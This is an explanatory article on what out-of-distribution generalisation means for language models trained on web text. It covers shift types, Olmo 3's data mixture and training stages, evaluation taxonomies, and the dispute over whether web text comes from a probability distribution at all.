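# Out-of-distribution generalisation in language models trained on web text: what it means and why the distribution is disputed

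## Training data, test data and the idea of a distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to do well on inputs unlike those in its training data. In statistics, a distribution assigns a probability to everything that could turn up in a sample. Out-of-distribution generalisation matters for the reliability and safety of AI systems because people use models in ways that the training data did not cover. Researchers broadly agree on what the term means for a model with a small, labelled training set, such as a photograph classifier, but disagree on what it means for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from trillions of words of web text.

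It can be hard to say whether an input to a language model is out of distribution. An AI safety researcher who writes as eggsyntax illustrated this with a made-up word. The researcher told a model that a "fnurzle" is an object that is pink, round, made of glass, noisy, corrugated, sparkly and 2.5 inches across, then asked what would happen if someone standing in a living room let go of one. The model sensibly answered that it would probably shatter on the floor, perhaps with some noise, and that the pieces might scatter or roll. Almost certainly nobody had written this question before, but the web has many descriptions of glass objects and hard floors, and many invented words with definitions. Whether the question was out of distribution depends on what the distribution is, and the standard definitions come from a much simpler setting than a chatbot.

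### The standard definitions

In supervised learning, the simpler setting, a model learns from examples that come with the correct answer. For example, a classifier might read product reviews and label each one positive or negative. If x is a review, y is its correct label and f is the classifier, then f(x) is the label the classifier gives.

A distribution P gives every possible pair of input and answer a probability, and all these probabilities add up to 1. Each one splits into two factors:

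P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor is how often the input x occurs, and the second is how often y is the correct answer for that input.

The support of P is the set of inputs that can turn up at all:

supp(P) = {x : P(x) > 0}

For continuous inputs, such as measurements, any single exact value usually has probability zero, so the definition of support needs adjusting. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the usual mathematical definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has probability above zero.

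Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from the same P and none of them affects the others. The probability of a whole dataset is then the product of the probabilities of its members:

P(dataset) = P(x₁, y₁) · P(x₂, y₂) · … · P(xₙ, yₙ)

Reviews picked at random from everything customers have posted come close to this. A hundred reviews from one angry customer do not.

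To measure mistakes, let the loss ℓ(f(x), y) be 0 when the classifier is right and 1 when it is wrong. The training error is the average loss on the n examples in the training set:

training error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

In words, it is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The expected risk replaces this average over a dataset with an average over the whole distribution:

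R(f, P) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y), summed over all possible pairs

This is the error rate that the classifier would show on an endless stream of fresh examples from P. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody knows P. Developers therefore estimate it with the test error, which applies the training-error formula to m examples that they kept out of training:

test error = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f(xⱼ), yⱼ)

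Training error is a poor substitute for test error. The chapter *Generalization* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains why with an example of two students. One memorises the answers to every past exam. The other has a worse memory but picks up patterns, and gets 90% of questions right whether they are old or new. The memoriser scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but may be unable to answer new ones.

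Testing on held-out examples reveals whether a classifier has only memorised its training data. Because the classifier is fixed before testing, estimating its error is like estimating any other average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the test error on m i.i.d. examples differs from the expected risk by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 test reviews, the probability of a difference greater than two percentage points is below one in a thousand.

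The guarantee covers only new draws from the same distribution. The test examples come from P, so they estimate the risk under P. If users send reviews from another distribution Q, the inequality still holds for R(f, P), but the relevant risk is now R(f, Q). *Dive into Deep Learning* stresses that generalising from P to Q requires strong assumptions about how the two are related. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, says the problem is unsolvable without assumptions about the task.

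*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats any problem in which the training and test distributions differ as out-of-distribution, and the case in which they are equal as the standard learning problem. This formal definition is very broad. In Arjovsky's example, a translation system learns from United Nations documents. New UN documents are in-distribution, but requests from ordinary users are out of distribution if they differ statistically in any way, even just in sentence length or word frequencies.

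### How distributions shift

Because a distribution has two factors, it can change in more than one way, and the literature has names for the common cases.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs to label. The correct label is still "dog", but the pictures look different. The shift would not harm a model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly, but most models only approximate it, and do so best where they had the most data. For example, a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can be accurate there and badly wrong further along.

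In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y), the way each class looks, stays the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier that is trained on data from when the disease was rare and used when it is common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 7.5% chance of having it. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, that chance rises to 47%, even though the disease looks the same on an X-ray.

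The relation between input and answer can also change, which researchers call concept shift or concept drift. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give Google Flu Trends as the outstanding example. This system estimated the spread of influenza from people's web searches, and it stopped working when the link between searches and flu cases changed. For text, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a word that once signalled a negative opinion but has become slang for something good.

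Giving a shift one of these names does not show that the diagnosis is correct. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) considers the most common mistake in the area to be naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable.

### A new mixture and a new kind of input

Return to the review classifier, and suppose that it labels 95% of short reviews correctly but only 70% of long ones. Its overall accuracy depends on the mixture. If 90% of the reviews are short, it scores

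0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

If half are short, it scores

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The score has dropped by ten points although the classifier hasn't changed and no new kind of input has appeared. Zhao calls this subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of groups that were already present. The second test is out of distribution by the formal definition. The drop is also fully predictable, because anyone who knows the classifier's accuracy on short reviews and on long ones can calculate its score for any mixture of the two, as long as the kind of reviews within each group doesn't change.

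The formal definition compares two distributions, so it does not apply to single inputs. In the example, one long review could have come from either mixture, so the definition cannot be used to classify that review alone as out of distribution. For a single input, the natural question is whether it lies in the support.

Now add something that was absent from training. The website introduces a chilli-pepper symbol, and 20% of reviews soon consist of that symbol and nothing else. The rest are half short and half long. If a is the classifier's accuracy on the new reviews, its overall score is

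0.4 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% + 0.2 × a = 66% + 0.2 × a

which lies anywhere between 66% and 86%. The old test results do not narrow this range at all.

More data of the old kind would not help either, as a short proof by Zhao shows when applied to the reviews. Suppose customers use the chilli pepper as praise in one world and as a complaint in another, and all other reviews are the same in both. The training data is then the same, so the same training procedure produces the same classifier in both worlds. Whatever label it gives the chilli pepper is wrong in one of them, so if it scores 100% on the new reviews in the first world, it scores 0% in the second. No method that uses only the old reviews can therefore guarantee a good result in both.

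A classifier will still label the chilli pepper. The label depends on the classifier's inductive bias, meaning whatever in the model or its training makes it extend its data in one way rather than another that fits equally well. This bias may happen to suit the world the classifier is used in, and much of machine learning's practical success outside its training data depends on biases that do. The proof allows for this, but it shows that the training data alone cannot guarantee that a bias is suitable.

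The names for kinds of shift are also hard to apply to inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Chen and Xia show that P(y | x) is mathematically arbitrary for these inputs, because any values are consistent with the training distribution. The training distribution therefore doesn't determine whether the relation between chilli peppers and opinions has "stayed the same" or "changed". Their remedy is to compare the answers at a new input with the answers at nearby training inputs. This gives a definite quantity, but it requires deciding what counts as nearby.

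### From dog breeds to web text

These difficulties were mostly manageable for older image classifiers. Consider a model trained on labelled photographs to tell ten breeds of dog apart, which is then given a photograph of a cat. It outputs ten scores that add up to 1, one for each breed. There is no score for "cat", so every answer it can give is wrong. One breed can still score far higher than the rest, because the scores only rank the known breeds against each other. Everybody can agree that the cat is out of distribution, because the developers wrote the list of labels and set a rule for collecting pictures that excluded cats.

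Some cases were less clear even then. Arjovsky describes a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using pictures in which most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts. The classifier relies on the background colour, so it fails on cows on sandy beaches. Such cows may have been rare in the training set rather than absent, but someone could still find out by counting them.

Before a language model is trained, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the model repeatedly receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the token that came next becomes more probable. This reduces the average of −log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) over all the tokens in the data, which is small when the model gives high probability to what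 people wrote. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the data, which run up to a cutoff date, as "essentially the whole web or at least a massive portion of it". In post-training, developers train the model further on instructions with good answers, on comparisons in which people or other models preferred one reply to another, and on attempts at tasks that earn a reward when they succeed.

Pretraining on web text removes most of what made the cat an easy case. The "label" is the next token, and the vocabulary can spell out anything that anyone might write, so no input falls outside the list of possible answers as the cat did. Translation, arithmetic and film criticism all become the same task. Developers filter and combine text that already exists on the web, and companies decide how much of this process to disclose. Zhao models the pretraining data as a weighted mixture of many distributions,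 like the mixture of short and long reviews, but adds that the mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to state which kinds of text it covers. The review example depended on whether a kind of review made up a small share of the data or none of it. Outsiders rarely know this for a web corpus, and even the developer may struggle to find out whether a kind of text occurs once in ten billion documents or never. Some researchers go further and deny that web text is drawn from any distribution. Later training stages also use other data.

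*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs as blurry for models trained on web-scale text. In a discussion of what general reasoning means, eggsyntax, in *eggsyntax's shortform*, knew of no good way to tell which side of the line a problem falls on. One response is to use training data small enough to check. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. A model trained from scratch on these stories alone has seen essentially no typos, so the experimenters can add typos to a chosen share of the words and know that the typos are new to the model.

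Nobody has that kind of control over the fnurzle question. It is a single input, so the formal comparison of two distributions does not apply to it. We can still ask whether it falls within the support of the training distribution, but the answer depends on how we group inputs. Almost every new review is also a string that the training set does not contain, and the calculation in the review example worked only because someone had already sorted the reviews into short and long ones. The fnurzle prompt belongs to a kind that the web covers well if we group it with questions about dropping glass objects, but to a kind that did not exist until the researcher typed it if we treat it as a question about fnurzles.

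## How researchers define the training and test distributions of a language model

To judge whether the fnurzle question is out of distribution, a researcher first needs to know what data the model was trained on. A few developers publish enough to show this. Ai2 (2025), a non-profit research institute, released its Olmo 3 models in November 2025 with their entire pretraining dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers made that dataset and the data for every later training stage. Newer open models are trained in similar stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that began with 7.1 trillion tokens.

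### From the web to a training corpus

Most of Olmo 3's text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team started with 104 releases of the archive, which ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, documents that were very short, very long, or full of symbols or internal repetition, and documents that a language classifier did not identify as English. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents.

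Much of what remained was duplicate text, because the archive revisits the same sites and sites copy each other. Removing exact copies cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Removing near-copies, such as the same article under a different page header, cut it to 9.8 billion. The team then deleted repeats of passages of 500 bytes or more that occurred several times, keeping at least one copy. That removed another 14% of the text and left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the number in the crawl.

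These steps change which texts appear in the training data and how often, so a text's frequency on the web is a poor guide to its frequency in training. A French page may be in the crawl but, if the language filter works, it won't be in the corpus. A notice that a thousand websites copied word for word counts only once after deduplication.

The team next sorted the documents into 24 topics and used a classifier to divide each topic into 20 bands of quality. The classifier learned from examples of good text, taken from collections of answered questions and chatbot conversations, and examples of bad text, taken from ordinary web pages that had already passed another project's filters. "Quality" therefore means something close to "resembles a helpful answer", so favouring high-quality documents makes the corpus less like the web as a whole and more like the conversations in which people will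 use the model.

### Developers choose the mixture

A corpus with several sources is a mixture, which we can write as a weighted sum:

P(x) = w₁ · P₁(x) + w₂ · P₂(x) + … + wₖ · Pₖ(x)

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of text within source i, wᵢ is the share of training tokens from that source, and the weights add up to 1. Pᵢ can simply mean picking at random from the files collected, even though researchers dispute whether web text is a sample from any wider distribution. The table below compares the text available to the Olmo team with the text the team used, with figures calculated from Ettinger and colleagues' token counts.

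| Source | Share of available tokens | Share of training tokens (wᵢ) | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX formulas | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The team trained Olmo 3 on each piece of code three times on average, but left out at least two thirds of the web documents and repeated some of the rest. The team chose these numbers by experiment, not from any property of the web. They trained many small models of 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model; Olmo 3 has 7 or 32 billion), each on a different mixture of data, and measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on a set of benchmarks. They then used a regression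 to predict each benchmark result from the proportions of the mixture, and looked for the proportions with the best predicted average.

The supply of text limited the search because the team wanted about 6 trillion tokens in total and avoided using any source more than roughly four to seven times. Even if it used every mathematical web page seven times, that source would have a weight of only 4%. The team simply fixed some proportions, such as 75% web text and 25% code while it tuned the balance of programming languages. It also repeated good documents more often than mediocre ones. In one example plotted in the report, the worst 40% of a topic is left out and the best 5% appears seven times.

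When the team swapped in benchmarks that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure produced different mixtures, each favouring the ability tested. Developers who work this way choose the training distribution partly by looking at tests. A good score on those tests is then weaker evidence than it seems of how the model handles unfamiliar material, even if no test question entered the data. The Olmo team kept four benchmarks out of this process for that reason.

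Other researchers have chosen very different weights for similar material. The experiments in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) used sources from earlier Ai2 collections, but Wikipedia made up 6% of the tokens, about 140 times its share in Olmo 3's pretraining data, and Reddit made up 12%. Neither group made a mistake, because there is no correct weight for Wikipedia.

### Later stages of training

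Pretraining is followed by midtraining, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture to improve particular skills such as mathematics. For Olmo 3, the mixture had 100 billion tokens, about 58% of them from sources the team labels synthetic. For example, the team generated 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. It also removed the benchmark questions it found in the midtraining data.

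Midtraining added less than 2% to the number of tokens, yet the smaller model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Much of this gain came from the choice of data. In trial runs of equal length, a mixture without mathematics, code or worked reasoning led to a score of 27.5, and one that emphasised them led to 60.8. Pooling all the tokens into one training distribution would poorly describe what shaped the model, because the midtraining data would be a tiny part of the pool and the order of the data matters as well as the amount.

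Post-training began after a stage that taught the model to handle longer documents. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team collected about 2.3 million prompts with answers. Many of the prompts came from real conversations or existing problem sets, but other language models, such as DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers. The next stage used pairs of answers to 200,000 prompts. A large model wrote the better answer in each pair and a much smaller model wrote the worse one.

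The last stage, reinforcement learning, has no fixed dataset in the usual sense. The team supplied about 105,000 prompts, and the model wrote its own attempts at them. Software or another model scored each attempt, and training made the high-scoring attempts more likely. In its simplest form, the aim is to maximise

J(θ) = the average over prompts x of Σ π(y | x; θ) · r(x, y), summed over all possible attempts y

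where θ stands for the model's parameters, π(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model responds to prompt x with attempt y, and r is the reward. In a mathematics problem, r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the supervised setting, training changes the classifier and leaves the examples alone. Here θ also determines which attempts occur, so every adjustment to the model changes the data for the next adjustment.

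For example, if the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, the average reward is 0.25. In the Olmo team's method, the training signal for an attempt is its reward minus this average, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If the model later solves the problem all eight times, every signal is zero, and the team's software drops the problem from that round of training. The mix of problems that influence the model therefore changes as its abilities change.

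The team later extended this stage for the larger model from 750 training steps to 2,300, using the same prompts. The model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The prompts are public, but we can't tell from them which attempts the model learned from at step 750 or step 2,300.

### Out of distribution relative to a stage

A single P therefore describes a modern language model badly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose giving each stage its own distribution. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many tasks; the paper's wider argument is that such models need help from tools and outside sources.) In their definition, an input x is out of distribution for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution "in some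 specified sense", for example if

pₖ(x) < τₖ

where τₖ is a threshold for the stage. Another option is to estimate the stage's support and check whether x lies outside it. An input counts as out of distribution for the model as a whole if it is out of distribution for some stage that matters to the task.

Their example is a coding request in an unusual format, which may be familiar from pretraining but new to instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns from prompts with good answers. For instance, a user might paste in a table with one column of function names, one of inputs and expected outputs, and an empty one headed "code". Pretraining covers plenty of code and tables. But if instruction tuning contained only requests in full sentences, the model might add more made-up functions to the table instead of writing the code.

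Wang, Liu and colleagues classify this as a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. Asking for the same functions in a plain sentence would test that diagnosis. If the model then writes them correctly, it could already program, and the remedy is more varied instructions rather than more code.

The Olmo team ran into a similar problem when it added markers to the midtraining data to show where each turn of a conversation starts and ends. The markers were new to the model, which began to put them in its answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 49.43 to 0. A version with the same conversation layout but ordinary text for the markers scored 46.02. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the score fell mainly because the scoring software could no longer pick out the answers, so the zero was almost no evidence about the model's arithmetic.

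The definition separates failures that need different fixes, but its threshold is not fully specified. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls as the text gets longer. A single threshold for texts of all lengths could therefore classify a well-written page as out of distribution and two words of nonsense as in distribution.

Whether a text counts as in-distribution also depends on the mixture weights. If only source i gives a text more than a negligible probability, p(x) is approximately wᵢ · Pᵢ(x). Raising that source's weight 140-fold, the ratio between the two Wikipedia shares above, then makes the text about 140 times as probable, so it could cross the threshold even though neither the text nor the source has changed. For reinforcement learning, researchers also have to decide which version of the model supplies the distribution.

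Researchers must also decide which training stages count when they define the training distribution. If a question had to resemble the data from every stage to be in distribution, the fnurzle question would be out of distribution because it looks nothing like the mathematics problems in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. So would nearly everything else that people type into a chatbot. Counting only the stages relevant to the task avoids this, but researchers must then judge what the model needs for the task, which is often what they are trying to find out.

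### What outsiders can observe

Applying the definition also requires access to the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues call a training stage fully observable if a representative sample of its data is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset is available, and unobservable if there is no sample. Olmo 3's pretraining stage is fully observable. Its reinforcement learning stage is harder to classify because the prompts are public but the model's attempts at them were temporary. Outsiders can, however, generate new attempts with the versions of the model that Ai2 released.

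Most developers disclose far less about their models. Liu and colleagues note that the companies behind leading proprietary models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, release neither the models' parameters nor a clear account of their training data and methods. Many other developers release "open-weight" models, whose parameters are public, but disclose only part of the training corpus or none of it.

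*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) measured these gaps by checking 41 releases from 17 model families, none of them fully closed, against 24 criteria for disclosing how pretraining was done. The 27 open-weight releases met about five criteria on average, and the 14 more open ones met about 16. Of the 41 releases, 37 met the criterion for reporting the size of the dataset, but only three, all from the more open group, met the one for reporting which domains the text came from. We may therefore know that a typical open-weight model was trained on 15 trillion tokens but not know in what proportions its sources were mixed.

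No release, not even Olmo 3, met the criterion for reporting how much the training data overlap with the test data. Some developers had measured the overlap for selected benchmarks, but that was not enough to earn credit. Disclosure does not reliably improve with time. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta listed the sources and their proportions for the first Llama model, but its later reports contain no equivalent list.

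### Where the shift occurs

Researchers who build tests have to deal with the same stages from the other side. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language processing, with 619 experiments between them. They found no real agreement on which kinds of generalisation matter or how to test them. To make the experiments comparable, they proposed a taxonomy, known as GenBench, with five axes:

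- the motivation for the study, which may be practical, concern human-like cognition or fairness, or be to find out whether a model has learned the intended task
- the type of generalisation, for example to new combinations of familiar parts, new tasks, new languages or new domains
- the kind of shift, meaning whether the inputs, the answers or both change, or whether the researchers only assume a shift
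- the source of the shift, which can be natural differences between texts, a deliberate split of natural data, or generated data
- the locus of the shift, meaning the place in the development of the model where the two differing distributions meet.

The locus matters most for what "out of distribution" means, because it identifies the distributions being compared. GenBench has four options. The classic case is a train–test shift, as when a classifier learns from cows on grass and then has to recognise cows on sand. The other three apply to models with a pretraining stage. If researchers fine-tune such a model (train it further) on restaurant reviews and test it on hotel reviews, the shift is between fine-tuning and testing. If they fine-tune a model of web text on hospital records, the shift is between pretraining and the later training, which the taxonomy calls pretrain–train. If they skip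 fine-tuning and test the pretrained model directly on unusual questions, the shift is pretrain–test.

Two studies can both report out-of-distribution success in different senses. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on restaurant reviews and tested on hotel reviews. The hotel reviews are new relative to the fine-tuning data, but any large web corpus contains many hotel reviews. A good result shows that the model can apply a task it learned on restaurants to another subject covered in its pretraining data, but not that it can handle a subject missing from all of its training.

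The four options suit a model with one pretraining stage and one round of fine-tuning, where pretraining, fine-tuning and testing form three pairs. Olmo 3's reasoning model went through six stages, which form 21 pairs when the test is included. A researcher who calls a test of such a model "pretrain–test" would still have to say whether pretraining includes midtraining, which contained 100 variations on each MATH problem.

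### Early tests of ChatGPT

In early 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) looked for test data outside ChatGPT's training distribution in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*. Reports put the model's training cutoff in 2021, so the researchers avoided older benchmarks, which it might have seen, and chose two datasets that came out in 2022. One contained product reviews from the Indian online shop Flipkart, and the other contained descriptions of patients for a model to diagnose. Because OpenAI had not published the training data, the researchers had to assume what GenBench calls a pretrain–test shift.

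They tested ChatGPT on 331 reviews and the diagnoses of 100 patients. They scored each model from 0 to 100, combining how many of its labels were right with how many of the true labels it found. ChatGPT scored 60.6 on the reviews, the same as DeBERTa-L, a much smaller model. On the diagnoses it scored 20.2, ahead of the other models and well above the 4.0 expected from guessing.

Wang, Hu and colleagues doubted that the label "out of distribution" fitted the datasets and suggested "out-of-example" instead, since ChatGPT had not seen these particular items but had probably seen other product reviews and medical cases. Their remaining argument for a distribution shift was that language and topics change over time. A dataset's publication date is weak evidence of such a change, because the reviews in it can be older. There was also no comparable score on material known to be in-distribution,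 so the score of 60.6 could reflect a shift or the model's usual performance on product reviews.

### New proportions or new tasks

If a corpus already contains product reviews, medical cases and almost everything else, one could argue that subpopulation shift is the only kind that matters for large language models. People's requests would then change the proportions of familiar kinds of text without adding new kinds. In the notation of the mixture, the test distribution would be

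Q(x) = v₁ · P₁(x) + v₂ · P₂(x) + … + vₖ · Pₖ(x)

with the same components as in training and different weights. If the correct answers stay the same within each component, the error rate is as predictable as it was for the short and long reviews:

R(f, Q) = v₁ · R(f, P₁) + v₂ · R(f, P₂) + … + vₖ · R(f, Pₖ)

Predictable errors can still be large. In *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on what models learn in pretraining, Zhai (2025) says that the distribution always shifts between the pretraining data and the data of a later task. Zhai warns that an obvious response, giving more weight in training to the groups that will be common later, usually does not work as expected, and calls good generalisation under distribution shift extremely hard to achieve.

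Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that familiar components are not enough to describe the test distribution. In their view, tasks and formats shift too, several shifts can occur together, and nobody can list them all in advance. Their example is a medical question that involves an unfamiliar group of patients, a recent guideline and a new task format. If the guideline came out after the training cutoff, none of the Pᵢ contains it, so no choice of weights can turn the training mixture into the test distribution.

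The formula for R(f, Q) works only if the text within each component stays the same. A defender of the subpopulation view could assign the question to a broad component such as "medical text", but medical text that relies on a new guideline differs from the medical text that came before it. If the components are broad enough to cover almost any question, the known error rates no longer predict the result, while narrower components give better predictions but leave some questions out. The view that only proportions change is therefore plausible for requests that closely resemble past ones, but it fails for at least some of the requests that make out-of-distribution generalisation interesting.

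### Why one test set does not stand for others

Even when researchers agree on the training distribution, test data can differ from it in many ways, but many studies use only one out-of-distribution test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether success on one such set predicts success on others.

They used natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. For example, "A man is playing the guitar" implies "A man is making music" but not "A man is on stage". They fine-tuned four sizes of Meta's OPT model and three sizes of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, each on up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested each model on the dataset it was fine-tuned on and on seven others.

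The results depended heavily on the test set. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model got 96.1% right on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI. On PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, it got 49.7%, which is about chance. Researchers would have concluded that the model generalised well if MNLI had been their only outside test, and that it did not generalise at all if they had used only PAWS. Every model did badly on at least one test set, but they did not all do badly on the same one.

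A model that improves at the original task will often improve on several other test sets as well, which can make the sets look more closely related than they are. Boglioni and colleagues therefore removed this common influence. They saved versions of each model, called checkpoints, at several points t during fine-tuning. For each outside test set d, they fitted a curve fᵈ that predicts a checkpoint's score on d from its score on the original task. The residual is the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

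eₜᵈ = (score on d at checkpoint t) − fᵈ(score on the original task at checkpoint t)

The partial correlation between two test sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals, which are the differences between actual and predicted scores. Suppose a hypothetical checkpoint scores 80% on the original task, and its predicted scores are therefore 70% on test set A and 60% on test set B. If it actually scores 75% and 55%, its residuals are +5 and −5 percentage points. If most checkpoints that beat the prediction on A fall short of it on B, the partial correlation is negative.

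The researchers found no overall pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and neither choice of fine-tuning data made them consistently higher. How closely results on two test sets correlate therefore depends on the model, so a researcher cannot pick one set in advance to represent the rest.

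The largest models usually had the best unadjusted scores on most of the sets, so a general ranking of models may hold when the test changes. However, doing better or worse on one set than the original task predicts did not carry over to the others, and people usually mean this kind of better-than-predicted performance when they say a model generalises robustly. The size of the effect is uncertain. Scores varied a lot between runs because there were so few training examples. Neighbouring checkpoints in a run are also similar, so each correlation rests on fewer independent observations than the number of checkpoints suggests. All the tests concerned one task, and no model had more than 32 billion parameters.

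In this study, "out of distribution" means different from the fine-tuning examples. Boglioni and colleagues could not establish whether the pretraining data included the test sets. Their indirect checks were mostly inconclusive, although they found no sign that the models had memorised the test sets outright. OLMo 2's training data are public, but the researchers found such a large corpus harder to search directly than they had expected.

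## Whether web text comes from a probability distribution at all

A developer who picks training documents at random from a collection of files samples from a probability distribution, because the mixture weights give each document a definite probability of being picked. Researchers disagree about whether the files themselves came from a distribution. Learning theory usually treats them as a sample from a data-generating distribution P, which produced the existing text and could produce more. If no such P exists, a prompt can't be in or out of distribution in the sense learning theory uses, even for a model like Olmo 3, whose training data is public.

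### The case against true distributions

Höltgen and Williamson (2026) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that no true distribution generates data about people. Their paper, for the 2026 ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, concerns predictions such as whether a borrower will default or a student will drop out.

They start from the view that people construct probabilities rather than discover them. They accept distributions as an adequate description of gambling, where a device such as a roulette wheel repeats the same process. But they argue that a loan record only contains facts about one borrower and whether that borrower repaid, with no repeated process behind it, so they reject the idea that people are samples from a distribution.

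The supposed distribution also depends on choices that often go unstated. Someone's risk of developing lung cancer in the next year usually means the share of similar people who develop it. That share depends on whether "similar" means similar in age, country, smoking or diet, and with enough details only one person fits the description. The time period also matters. Höltgen and Williamson trained models to predict income using 2014 data from the four biggest US states, and the models did worse on each later year. Any probability of a high income given someone's attributes therefore needs a date.

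When inputs are detailed, each probability is based on very few cases. Suppose that three people in a population share the same recorded attributes and that two of them default. In the standard picture, 2/3 is a rough estimate of the true default probability for such people, and more data would improve it. But if these three are the only people with those attributes, there are no more data to collect. Höltgen and Williamson hold that there is no true probability to estimate, and that the aim is to find rules that predict well on average across the population. They note that models with almost equal overall accuracy commonly differ by 20 to 40 percentage points in their predictions for the same person. These differences fit their view, but they would also occur if true probabilities existed and the data were too sparse to reveal them.

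Finally, i.i.d. sampling allows the same person to be drawn repeatedly, whereas a bank with records of past borrowers wants predictions about other people. Höltgen and Williamson argue that guarantees of ever-improving predictions depend on these imaginary repeat draws, and so are too strong for people whose attributes are unlike anyone's in the data.

Most of this shows only that P is unspecified or inaccessible, not that it does not exist. A defender of P can answer that it becomes definite once someone states the population, the period and the attributes. But stating these defines only a set of proportions in a particular group of people, and researchers can study those proportions without assuming that a distribution produced them.

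### Extending the argument to web text

Höltgen and Williamson caution that not all of their arguments carry over to language models. They suggest that many languages may be stable enough that assuming a distribution does no harm, although they mention the treatment of dialects as a related pitfall. Applying the whole argument to web text therefore extends their case.

The population is at least as hard to choose for text as for borrowers. "Web text" could mean every page that was ever online, the pages that one crawler had reached by the end of 2024, or only those in English. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) records an anonymous reviewer's argument that training sets are now so large that they are "the entire data universe" and not a sample. The paper replies that this would be true only if they contained all human speech and writing. Anything less is a sample, and an unrepresentative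 one, because people have unequal access to technology and platforms such as Facebook keep huge amounts of text private. The reviewer could still define the population as the corpus itself, so that nothing was missing, but results about that population would not extend to questions people ask in the future.

The problem of the three borrowers is more extreme for text, because a language model predicts each token from everything before it. The words "the glass fell and" appear many times on the web, so the share of cases where "broke" comes next is fairly steady. The first 200 words of a particular blog post usually appear only once, apart from copies, so whichever word comes next has an observed share of 100%.

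Some guarantees for language models assume that the text comes from a probability distribution. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) derives one for individual tokens without assuming that they are independent. It applies when the next tokens are "resampled" for contexts in the training data, but not to different contexts. Resampling is easy to picture at the start of a sentence, where many words could come next. In the middle of a blog post, it requires assuming that the writer could have chosen other words, each with a definite probability that the corpus doesn't record.

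Unlike a person, the same text can occur more than once. Two users can type the same short question, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that about 50% of the documents in RedPajama, an open training corpus, are duplicates. These repeats are weak support for i.i.d. sampling, because many are copies of each other and therefore not independent.

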